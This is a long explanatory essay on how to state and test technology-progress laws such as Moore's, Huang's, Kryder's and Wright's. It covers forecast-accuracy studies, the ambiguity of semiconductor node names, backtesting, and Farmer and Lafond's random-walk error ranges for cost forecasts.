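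NVIDIA's specifications for two data-centre chips happen to give the same factor of 25, though Huang may have had another comparison in mind. The K40 of 2013 could perform about 5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. The V100 of 2017 could perform 15.7 trillion of these, or 125 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers in units built specifically for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. The gain breaks down as follows:

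| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dedicated matrix units | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Larger chip (815 mm² instead of 551 mm²) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Everything else, including denser transistors | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 25 | 4.6 |

Lower precision and the larger chip together account for about a third of the doublings, and the matrix units account for more than 40%. These changes made AI programs run much faster, since neural networks usually tolerate less precise arithmetic. A weather simulation using 32-bit numbers would have run about three times as fast.

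Some of these gains also can't continue for long. A designer can halve 32-bit numbers only five times before reaching a single bit, and the largest GPU dies, such as the H100's, have almost no room left to grow. Extrapolating the total gain therefore assumes that engineers will keep finding new improvements of the same size.

Huang's other well-known example also used more hardware. He compared six days of training the image-recognition network AlexNet on two GPUs with 18 minutes on NVIDIA's DGX-2 server, a speed-up of about 500-fold. The DGX-2 has 16 GPUs, so the speed-up per GPU is about 60-fold.

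At constant precision, the evidence is mixed. The speed of NVIDIA's leading consumer card rose from 35.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second in 2020 to 82.6 trillion in 2022, a factor of 2.3, which satisfies Huang's law. But Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research organisation Epoch AI found that operations per dollar doubled only about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. The law doesn't cover price, so this doesn't refute it, but a buyer with a fixed budget would have seen slower progress than the law suggests.

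### How often technology forecasts succeed

Several studies have tried to measure how often forecasts in general succeed, which a handful of famous laws can't show. The studies collected old forecasts and checked what happened.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would.

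Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The subjects included population and the economy as well as technology. Researchers at her company, Bryce Space and Technology, looked for evidence of each event, and a senior analyst checked their work. They could verify 435 of 761 forecasts. About 35% of these succeeded, and the rate for the 128 technology forecasts was similar, at 37%. The results for the five methods with more than a few forecasts were:

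| Method | Forecasts | Reports | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 3 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 1 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 5 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 4 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 1 | 16% |

Trend extrapolation does best, which is encouraging for proposed scaling laws, but its 80 forecasts come from only three reports. Their success rates were 68% for a NASA report on space, 43% for a United Nations report on urban population and 20% for a report on agriculture. The poor result for experts comes almost entirely from one 1964 RAND Corporation study. The differences between methods could therefore reflect the subject or quality of a particular report as much as the method itself.

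Mullins also concluded that every method beats a random guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time, but her test doesn't support this for experts. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method that isn't significantly worse isn't necessarily better. The experts' observed success rate was below 21%. Quantitative trends did well enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

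Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that a forecast's horizon had almost no effect on its success. In her collection, 34% of forecasts succeeded at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. One likely reason is that she had no short-term forecasts for comparison. Another is that the permitted error grows with the horizon, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one.

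This tolerance is generous for exponential trends. If a quantity doubles every two years, a ten-year forecast can be wrong by 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8, and still count as a success. Moore's 1965 forecast passes easily, since chips were about one year behind schedule after ten years. Kryder and Kim's forecast fails by a wide margin.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported much higher accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

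Kott and Perconti used an easier test. They counted a forecast as true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a qualified prototype, and even if it had arrived twenty years early. They gave partial credit and excluded vague statements. They also treated "it is possible that" as a plain prediction, which worked against the forecasters. Their result suggests that informed people can often identify which technologies will exist in a few decades, but it provides little support for a claim that a quantity will reach a given level in a given year.

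Accuracy also seems to depend on the subject of the forecast. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about information technology scored 0.87 and those about physical technology 0.65. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found a similar gap in 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel of eight judged fewer than half of all the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Albright suggested that steady improvements in capability and cost were already visible in those fields in 1967.

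All these studies have serious limits. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that the study's results were difficult to learn from. The most relevant success rates for a hardware forecast dated ten or more years ahead are 14% and 37%, because they come from technology forecasts that had to get the date roughly right. Forecasts of computing trends may do better, but neither study reports them separately at long horizons.

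### Survivorship among named laws

People usually call a trend a law only after it has done well. Kryder's law got its name at the end of the fastest fifteen years of growth in disk density, and the slowdown began five years later. Trends that fail early rarely get a name, so a list of famous laws makes technology look more predictable than it is. Even among the trends on the list, an unusually good run is partly luck, so forecasters should expect slower growth after one.

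The failed forecasts aren't all independent. Clock speeds stopped rising and gains in energy efficiency slowed because voltages stopped falling, so these count as roughly one failure. Hard drives are a separate case, with different physics and manufacturers.

The table scores each forecast in doublings, and negative numbers mean less progress than forecast. Koomey's and Huang's laws had no dated targets, so the table uses the levels implied by their stated rates.

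| Law or forecast | Target | Result | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, industry roadmap of 2001 | 11.5 GHz in 2010 | about 4 GHz | −1.5 |
| Clock speed, Intel in 2002 | 30 GHz by 2010 | about 4 GHz | −2.9 |
| Koomey's law, from 2000 | 83-fold gain by 2010 | 14-fold | −2.5 |
| AMD's efficiency goal of 2014 | 25-fold gain by 2020 | 31.7-fold | +0.3 |
| Kryder and Kim, capacity | 40 TB in 2020 | about 2 TB | −4.3 |
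| Kryder and Kim, price | $1 per TB in 2020 | about $19 per TB | −4.2 |
| Disk industry roadmap of 2014 | 100 TB by 2025 | 40–44 TB | −1.3 to −1.2 |
| Huang's law, 32-bit speed of consumer cards | 2-fold gain, 2020–2022 | 2.3-fold | +0.2 |

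## Stating a law so that it can fail

We can score the forecasts in the table above only because somebody put a quantity, a level and a year in writing. Even then, the wording left room for argument. Kryder and Kim's score, for example, depends on which of two reported capacities counts as their forecast. The first step in testing a new law is therefore to write it down so precisely that a stranger could judge it years later without asking the author what it meant. The written claim needs seven entries:

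1. the quantity and its unit
2. the starting value, its date and who measured it
3. the rate, or the formula that replaces it
4. the target level and date
5. the source that will settle the claim
6. interim milestones
7. the result that would count as failure

### The quantity and its unit

A vague unit makes every later entry vague, and process nodes are the clearest example. Intel's 22 nm process had 26 nm gates, a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 40 nm and current-carrying fins 8 nm wide, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. In the same article, Intel veteran Paolo Gargini says the node number had "absolutely no meaning" by then. Even the industry's roadmap, IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), has a figure titled "Industry unrealistic node nomenclature".

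"Equivalent to X nm" has no fixed meaning, and even one organisation's usage can change within a few years. The Belgian research centre imec publishes a long-range roadmap for the chip industry. In an earlier edition, reported by SemiWiki, the 3 nm node had a gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring gates) of 44–48 nm. In the 2026 edition, the 2 nm node, N2, has a gate pitch of 48 nm. *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, an older imec presentation by Samavedam, gave 42–45 nm for the 2 nm node and 40–44 nm for A14, the 1.4 nm node. A14 now has a gate pitch of 45 nm. Huawei, which promises something "equivalent to 1.4 nm" for 2031, could therefore be promising a gate pitch that imec once assigned to 2 nm.

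The table compares the names with the planned dimensions, using imec's 2026 figures from Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). Designers build logic from standard cells, whose width is a whole number of gate pitches, so the density of a given cell is proportional to 1 / (gate pitch × cell height). The last column shows how much density would grow if the names were real lengths.

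| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 | Density implied by the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 | 1 |
| A14 ("1.4 nm") | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| A5 ("0.5 nm") | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 | 16 |
| A3 ("0.3 nm") | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 | 44 |

From N2 to A3 the names imply 5.5 doublings of density, but the planned dimensions give only 1.7, or one about every seven years.

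Stating the density itself is simpler, but a proposer who insists on the word "equivalent" can publish a formula for it. SemiWiki plotted the node names of 54 processes from 12 companies against gate pitch multiplied by metal pitch (the distance between neighbouring wires), and used the fitted curve to give each process a "standard node". Intel's 14 nm process came out at 12.4.

### Two ways to measure density

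Bohr's weighted average, mentioned earlier, uses a NAND gate, a small cell with two inputs and four transistors, and a scan flip-flop, a larger cell that stores one bit:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop / its area)

The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design, according to Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* works through the calculation for Intel's 10 nm process:

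1. The cell is 8 × 34 nm = 272 nm high.
2. The NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, or 3 × 54 nm = 162 nm.
3. Four transistors in 272 × 162 nm² come to 90.8 million per mm².
4. The flip-flop has about 121 million per mm².
5. The weighted average is 0.6 × 90.8 + 0.4 × 121, or about 102.9 MTr/mm².

Intel reported 100.8, which is only 2% lower.

Bohr rejected the more obvious method of dividing a chip's transistor count by its area, because the result depends heavily on the design. For example, a large cache of dense memory cells makes a chip look more advanced than its process is. His formula excludes memory, analog circuits and the space that designers leave around hot spots, as WikiChip notes. The density it gives is therefore a different quantity from the density of a finished chip, and a forecast of one can't be checked against the other.

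The choice of unit can also favour whoever proposes it. Merritt (2017), in *Foundries Need Clear Benchmarks*, called Intel's metric "somewhat self-serving" and suspected that rivals stayed silent because Intel was ahead on density. This is a good reason to record a second measure alongside the proposed one, though it doesn't make Intel's formula wrong.

In 2020 Philip Wong of Stanford University and his collaborators proposed a three-part metric that gives the density of logic transistors, the density of bits in main memory, and the density of connections between the two. Wong told IEEE Spectrum that two-dimensional scaling was ending and that the industry needed another way to quantify its future. With this metric, a company that connects memory more closely to its processor can show progress even if its transistors stay the same size. But a law stated in these terms needs a separate rate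 for each density, because otherwise its author can decide afterwards which of the three counts.

Stacking dies also makes transistor density ambiguous. If a company places one die on top of another, each with 400 million transistors per mm², the stack has 800 million per mm² of footprint but still 400 million per mm² of silicon. The claim has to specify which area it uses.

### The starting value, the rate and the date

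An error in the starting value shifts the whole forecast. WikiChip gives 44.67 MTr/mm² for Intel's 14 nm process of 2014 and 37.22 for a later version called 14++, while Intel's figure for 14 nm was 37.5. The gap between 44.67 and 37.5 is a quarter of a doubling, or six months of progress at the two-year rate. Starting from the lower number makes later improvement look faster, so the same people should measure the first and last values by the same method.

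The rate can be a doubling time or a formula. For an input relation, this entry also needs a forecast of the input. The rate must agree with the target. A fourfold gain in five years requires doubling every 2.5 years, so if the announcement gives a doubling time of two years, either the rate or the target is wrong.

A production target is easier to test if it includes a closing date and a minimum volume. Rapidus, a Japanese chip maker, planned to begin mass production of 2 nm chips in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) reports that the company later specified the second half of fiscal 2027, which ends on 31 March 2028. Rapidus has since postponed some of the chips to the year ending in March 2029 or later and now describes its schedule as phased, according to UA.News' *Rapidus delays mass production of some advanced chips until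 2029*. If it ships one product in early 2028, observers could reasonably disagree about whether it met the original target, which gave neither a closing date nor a minimum volume.

Phrases such as "as early as" cause a similar problem. IBM says its 0.7 nm design could enter production within five years at the earliest, and no delay would prove that wrong.

### Evidence, milestones and failure

The claim should name the data source that will be used to test it, preferably one that the proposer doesn't control. Bohr wrote that reverse-engineering firms "can readily verify the data" for his metric, and firms such as TechInsights do publish density estimates. But a source can stop providing data, as Burg and Ausubel found with Intel. The claim therefore needs a backup source and a rule for what happens if neither source provides the data. If the proposer withholds the necessary data, it seems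 fair to count the claim as failed.

Milestones, which can be intermediate values of the forecast quantity or technical steps that have to come first, can show that a forecast is off track before its final date. Rapidus had working transistors in July 2025 and planned to demonstrate SRAM, the memory used inside processors, by the summer of 2026. It had not done so by November, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Tom's Hardware. SRAM is a useful test because its repeated structures expose defects that single transistors may not show. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Rapidus hasn't confirmed a delay to its first chips, but the missed step was evidence, more than a year ahead, that the March 2028 deadline might be missed.

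Finally, the claim needs a numerical condition for failure. "Progress slows significantly" is too vague, because the author can always say that a slowdown wasn't significant. The law should also fail if progress is much faster than predicted. If a quantity doubles every 18 months, a law that predicts 30 months is wrong. The allowed margin of error depends on past forecast errors, which the next section covers.

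### A law and its target can come apart

A company can meet a target even if the law behind it is false, for instance by spending more. Anyone who tested a law about manufacturing with NVIDIA's transistor count per package would have mistaken the addition of a second die for an improvement in the manufacturing process.

A company can also miss the target when the law is true. In the earlier sensor example, slower growth in production means the cost reaches $50 later, even if the cost relation holds exactly.

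Reaching a target is also weak evidence for a new law if the older trend would have reached it anyway. AMD aimed for a 25-fold gain in efficiency over six years, when the existing trend would have given about a fivefold gain. If AMD had aimed for fivefold, success would not have been evidence of anything new. The form should therefore include the older trend's forecast for the same date.

### How claims escape testing

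People can rescue a failing law by changing the quantity it describes. Tuomi notes that people eventually stretched Moore's Law to cover even social development. Sometimes the change has a good engineering reason. In imec's 2026 roadmap, the gate pitch stays at 42 nm from the A10 node, in about 2030, to A5, and further density gains come mostly from shorter cells. The headline of *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes this as redefining Moore's Law. A law that predicted a shrinking gate pitch would have failed, while a law about density would need only a slower rate, not a new definition.

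An author who recalculates the doubling time after each new result will always appear to be right, because any two measurements of a growing quantity give some doubling time. Moore's change from one year to two was different because he announced the new rate in advance and gave reasons for it.

The choice of product can also hide a slowdown. Suppose a typical chip doubles in performance every four years, which is 2.5 doublings in ten years. If the proposer starts with a typical chip and ends with the best one available, which is two doublings ahead of the typical chip at that time, the record shows 4.5 doublings, or one every 2.2 years.

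If a claim uses the word "equivalent", its author can make it come true by relabelling the product. TechPowerUp reported that Intel renamed its 10 nm Enhanced SuperFin process "Intel 7", dropping the nanometre unit but keeping a number that suggests a comparison with 7 nm processes. A forecast that Intel would reach "7" could have come true on the day of the announcement without any change to the manufacturing process.

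### Revising a claim fairly

Authors can still revise a law. Planners need the best current estimate, so an author who learns that a predicted date is unrealistic should say so. If critics treat every revision as an admission of failure, authors will delay bad news or make their claims vaguer.

The dates in imec's roadmap have moved repeatedly. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* put A7, the 0.7 nm node, at about 2030, and the roadmap's 2026 edition puts it at 2033. The 0.3 nm node slipped from 2035 to 2038 in little more than a year, according to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*.

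A change in the date for CFET, a design that stacks one transistor on top of another, is harder to score. In *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, imec expected CFET to arrive with A7, which would mean 2033 on the 2026 roadmap. A Chinese news report from November, 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), says imec's chief executive expects commercial use only in 2036, with the 0.5 nm generation. The date moved by three years in about six months, but the mid-2026 roadmap had presented A7 only as a possible starting point, and no manufacturer has announced a production schedule. A fair record would include the roadmap's hedge as well as the two dates.

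The record of a revision should contain the old and new wording, the date, the reason and the latest measurement at the time. The old claim should stay on the record and be scored when its date arrives. The new claim should get credit only for results that come after it, since its author chose it knowing the earlier ones. If the unit changes, the author should also recalculate the old series in the new unit, so readers can see whether the change hides a slowdown. Timing also matters, because only a revision made before a missed milestone gives planners time to react.

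### A completed form

Suppose a fictional chip maker, Halden, announces that the logic density of its chips will double every 30 months. Until now it has doubled every four years.

| Entry | Halden's claim |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Logic density by Bohr's formula, in MTr/mm² of silicon, for the densest process on which Halden has sold at least one million chips |
| Starting value | 200 on 31 December 2026, measured by an independent laboratory on a chip it bought |
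| Rate | 200 × 2^(t/2.5), where t is years since the start |
| Target | 800 by 31 December 2031 |
| Settling source | The same laboratory, or a second named one if it stops publishing; if Halden prevents measurement, the claim fails |
| Milestones | The yearly levels below, and a working memory test chip on the next process by 31 December 2027 |
| Failure of the target | Less than 800 on the closing date |
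| Failure of the law | More than half a doubling above or below the law's level at the end of any year |
| Older trend | Doubling every four years from the same starting value |

Half a doubling is a factor of 1.41, which gives these milestones in MTr/mm²:

| End of | Law's level | Law fails below | Law fails above | Older trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 264 | 187 | 373 | 238 |
| 2028 | 348 | 246 | 492 | 283 |
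| 2029 | 459 | 325 | 650 | 336 |
| 2030 | 606 | 429 | 857 | 400 |
| 2031 | 800 | 566 | 1,131 | 476 |

Density rises in steps because Halden introduces a new process only every two years. If new processes arrive in late 2028 and late 2030, each 1.74 times as dense as the last, density will be exactly on the law's line at the end of both years. It will still be 606 at the end of 2031, so Halden will miss its target by 0.4 doublings even though the law has passed every test. Conversely, if the second process arrives a year late and reaches 800, Halden will meet its target, but the law will already have failed because density was still 348 at the end of 2030.

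The older trend first falls below the permitted range in 2030. Narrowing the margin to 0.3 doublings would rule out the older trend a year earlier, but it would also reject the new law in 2027, when density would be 0.4 doublings below the line because the next process wasn't due yet. A customer who has to choose a supplier before the end of 2030 therefore can't use these density milestones to tell whether Halden's new law is better than its old trend.

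## Backtesting a law and putting an error range on its dates

The margin in Halden's form was half a doubling, with no justification given. A sensible margin depends on how wrong similar forecasts have been. For transistor costs, which have a 38-year record, the 95% range on a ten-year forecast is a factor of six to ten, or three to five years in date, either way. With only five or six years of data, the range is far wider.

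### Why a good fit is weak evidence

People who propose a law often support it with its R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line explains. *From Sputnik to Starship*, for example, finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into space fell by 0.34% for every 1% increase in the cumulative payload launched, with an R² of 0.791 for the whole period and 0.953 since the turn of the century. These figures measure how closely the line follows the data it was fitted to, not how far off a forecast made in 2000 would have been.

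R² will also be high when two quantities each move steadily in one direction, whether or not one affects the other. Cumulative payload can only rise, so any cost that falls over time will correlate with it to some extent. Lafond and colleagues found a warning sign of such spurious relations in about half of their 51 data sets when they compared levels of cost with levels of cumulative production.

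Adding parameters improves a law's fit to past data but can make its forecasts worse. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested a law from the economist William Nordhaus in which cost depends on both time and cumulative production. The law fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the paper left it out of the final comparison. The law had overfitted, meaning that its extra parameter had adjusted to noise in the data.

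A backtest avoids rewarding fit because the forecaster never sees the data used for scoring:

1. Choose a past year and hide everything after it.
2. Fit the law to the data that remain.
3. Forecast every later year for which there is a measurement.
4. Record each error together with its horizon, the number of years ahead.
5. Move the starting year forward by one and repeat.

The tester should run the same procedure on a baseline forecast, a simple rule that the new law has to beat. Continuing the recent average rate is a good baseline for most technologies. A law that can't beat the baseline may still explain something, but it doesn't improve the forecast.

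Some hindsight remains in a backtest, because the tester knows which technologies did well and may have chosen the law, or the quantity, for that reason. For example, a backtest of Kryder's law on disk data from 1990 to 2005 would have looked excellent, because the law got its name from the progress made in those fifteen years.

### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond turned the baseline into a statistical model with a known error range. Let yₜ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Their model, a random walk with drift, is

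yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm, and nₜ is a random shock with an average of zero. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility.

The usual alternative is to fit a straight line to the logarithms by regression. Suppose a shortage pushes a product's cost 20% above its trend. The regression forecaster expects the cost to return to the old line next year. The random-walk forecaster treats the shock as permanent and applies the usual rate of decline to the new, higher cost. Later shocks add to the first, so errors grow with the horizon even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

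The cost of solar electricity had risen for a few years before Nagy and colleagues' data ended in 2009, and their regression forecast began with a sharp drop back to the trend line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate than regression on average, especially at short horizons.

To make a forecast, they estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of data. The average of those changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m. The values in between cancel out of this average, but they are still needed to estimate the volatility.

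The error of a forecast τ years ahead has two sources. Each future year adds a shock with variance K², so τ years add τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and the forecaster applies it τ times, which adds τ²K²/m. The expected squared error is therefore K² × A, where

A = τ + τ²/m

The two parts of A are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the trend adds more to A than future shocks do.

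In practice the forecaster has to estimate K as well. Write K̂ for the estimate. The error divided by K̂√A then follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve whose tails are heavier when m is small. This gives a 95% range for the cost:

forecast × or ÷ e^(q × K̂ × √A)

where q is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution. It is 2.03 when m is 37 and 2.78 when m is 5.

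The expected squared error, in units of K̂², is A × (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) is 2 when m is 5. The formula does not apply when m is 3 or less, because the tails of the t distribution are then so heavy that the average squared error is infinite.

### What 6,391 forecasts showed

Farmer and Lafond began with cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and refined sugar. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year they fitted the drift and volatility to the latest five yearly changes, then forecast as far ahead as the data allowed. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for horizons of up to 20 years.

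They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool errors for transistors with those for milk. The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to A, as the model predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted.

The simplest explanation is autocorrelation, which here means that a year of unusually slow progress tends to precede another slow year. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. The corrected formula replaces A with A*/(1 + θ²), where

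A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × A

They found that θ = 0.63 reproduced the errors well at almost every horizon. To check this, they simulated thousands of data sets of the same size and shape as the real one. The real errors looked typical of the simulated ones when θ was 0.63, but when θ was 0.25, a gap as large as the observed one appeared in at most about 1% of simulations.

Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it made the errors fit, but the average θ measured directly from the cost records is only about 0.25. They point out that short records give poor estimates of θ, which could explain the gap. Something else, such as changes in the drift, may also have enlarged the errors, in which case the correction absorbs its effect. Even so, 0.63 is still the better choice for a planner, because it matches the errors forecasters would have made.

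In the same study, Farmer and Lafond tested how much history to use. Errors fell steadily as they increased m from 4 to 16, the longest window they tested in detail, so a forecaster should normally use the whole record. Progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast, but this bias was statistically significant only beyond 11 years, where they had much less data.

For someone interested in computer hardware, the test's main weakness is its choice of technologies. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the only hardware is transistors, DRAM, hard drives and laser diodes. Technologies with long records also supply far more forecasts than those with short ones. American milk, with 79 years of data, provides about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. The results hardly changed when Farmer and Lafond gave each technology equal weight, or when they repeated the test with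 random halves of the data.

Their selection rule is harder to defend. To decide whether a technology was improving, they used its full record, including years a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen. The rule removed nuclear power, whose costs rose. The error ranges therefore describe technologies that went on to improve, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance that a technology will.

The quality of the products also changed. A television from the end of the series was much better than one from the beginning, but the cost per set does not reflect this. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would probably make forecasts more accurate. Finally, they tested only unit costs, so using their formula for transistor density or computing speed assumes that those quantities behave the same way.

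### A range for transistor costs

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the transistor series has a drift of −0.50, which means that the cost falls by 39% in a typical year and halves about every 17 months. Its volatility is 0.24, so the fall is between 23% and 52% in about two years out of three.

With 38 years of data, m is 37. The five-year range without autocorrelation works out as follows:

1. A = 5 + 25/37 = 5.68, and its square root is 2.38.
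2. The exponent is 2.03 × 0.24 × 2.38 = 1.16.
3. The range is a factor of e^1.16, or 3.2, either way.

The central forecast is a fall in cost to 8.2% of its present level, with a range from 2.6% to 26%. Dividing the exponent by the drift converts the range to years, giving 1.16/0.50 = 2.3 years either way. The table repeats the calculation for ten years, for a forecaster with only five past changes, and for θ = 0.63.

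| Past changes (m) | Years ahead | Range, no autocorrelation | In date | Range, θ = 0.63 | In date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 5 | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 years | factor of 4.6 | 3.0 years |
| 37 | 10 | factor of 5.7 | 3.5 years | factor of 10 | 4.7 years |
| 5 | 5 | factor of 8.2 | 4.2 years | factor of 15 | 5.4 years |
| 5 | 10 | factor of 38 | 7.3 years | factor of 115 | 9.5 years |

The corrected formula is only approximate when m is 5, so the last two figures for θ = 0.63 are rough. Dividing by the drift is also a simplification, because the range keeps widening over time. If we read the dates off the edges of the ten-year range in the second row, without autocorrelation, the cost could reach its forecast level anywhere from 2.8 years early to 4.3 years late. Delays are likely to be longer than early arrivals even if the model is exactly right.

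Transistors also improved unusually steadily for such a fast-moving technology. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility (K) rises with the speed of improvement (|μ|), roughly as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|. For a drift of μ = −0.50, this gives K = 0.40, which would widen the five-year range from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 7. Faster progress therefore doesn't make dates much more certain, because volatility grows nearly as fast as the speed of improvement.

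Very short records are almost useless by themselves. With the same volatility and no autocorrelation, three past changes give a five-year range of a factor of 43, and two changes give a factor of more than 300,000. A single change, which is all that two measurements provide, is not enough to estimate the volatility. Someone who proposes a law from a few data points has to borrow an error range from other technologies and argue that those technologies are comparable.

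### Time trends against Wright's law

A time trend is the natural baseline for a target with a date, but Wright's law is a serious alternative. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant factor with each doubling of cumulative production. If it forecast much better than a time trend, the baseline should use cumulative production instead of time.

Nagy and colleagues tested this on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They compared six laws: Moore's law, Wright's law, the Nordhaus combination, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a law based on annual production alone, and one based on both annual and cumulative production. They fitted each law by regression to all the data before a given year and scored its forecasts of the logarithm of cost.

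Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's close behind. The law based on annual production did worse at short horizons, and the one based on both annual and cumulative production did worse at long horizons, probably because of its extra parameter. None of these differences was large. The size of the errors depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the law, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how volatile a technology is than from choosing between Moore's law and Wright's.

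Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with yearly changes, using five past changes for each forecast, as Farmer and Lafond had. The two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was only slightly better at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts, even though its forecasts used actual future production.

The two laws are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily because both fit the data, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. For transistors, dividing the cost drift of −0.498 by the growth rate of cumulative production, 0.582, gives a slope of −0.856 for Wright's law, close to Lafond and colleagues' direct estimate of −0.849.

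Adding up production over many years also smooths out its ups and downs. Under a formula derived by Lafond and colleagues, if production grows at 10% a year with a volatility of 10%, the growth of cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2%. Cumulative production then rises almost as steadily as time passes, so a law based on it is hard to distinguish from one based on time. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which production speeds up or slows down sharply for reasons unrelated to cost.

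The Second World War provided many such cases, because the US military ordered far more equipment for reasons that had little to do with its price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) that production experience and progress that didn't depend on production contributed about equally to lower costs. If this holds more widely, then when production slows, a pure time trend will forecast costs that are too low, and Wright's law will forecast costs that are too high.

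Solar power may provide another test. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. A time trend puts the cost of solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible production scenarios. They consider this gap of 0.6 to 0.9 doublings small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, and regard the choice between the laws as an open question.

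Wright's law also requires the forecaster to decide whose production to count. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, studied this choice for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. They varied whether production of one design, or in one region, also lowers costs for the others, and plausible assumptions led to widely different projected costs. The problem is worst for a young technology, because its own record is too short to show which assumption is right.

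The time trend is therefore the better first baseline for a dated target. If the tester has good reason to expect production growth to change, they should also run Wright's law and report both dates.

### From a range to a probability

The same formula gives the probability of reaching a target. The forecaster takes the gap between the target and the baseline forecast in natural logarithms, divides it by K̂√A (or the version corrected for autocorrelation), and looks up the result in the t distribution.

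Farmer and Lafond used this approach to estimate the chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. A drift of −0.10 gives an expected change of −1.7 over 17 years. With a volatility of 0.15, m of 33 and θ of 0.63, the standard error is 1.03. Zero change is 1.65 standard errors above the expected change, so the probability is about 5%.

Suppose the past 20 yearly changes in Halden's logic density have a volatility of 0.15. If its old trend of doubling every four years continued, density would reach 476 MTr/mm² at the end of 2031, compared with its target of 800. The gap in log terms is ln(800/476) = 0.52. The forecast's standard error is 0.375 without autocorrelation and 0.49 with θ at 0.63. Even if its new law were worthless, Halden would have a 9% chance of reaching its target with the smaller standard error and a 15% chance with the larger one.

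Even if the new law is true, the chance of reaching the target of 800 is only about 50%, because the target lies exactly on the law's line. A cautious company would promise less than it expects. At this volatility, and without autocorrelation, Halden could be 90% sure of reaching only about 510, barely above the old trend, even with a correct law. A customer who can't tolerate a shortfall should plan for a figure near 510 instead of 800.

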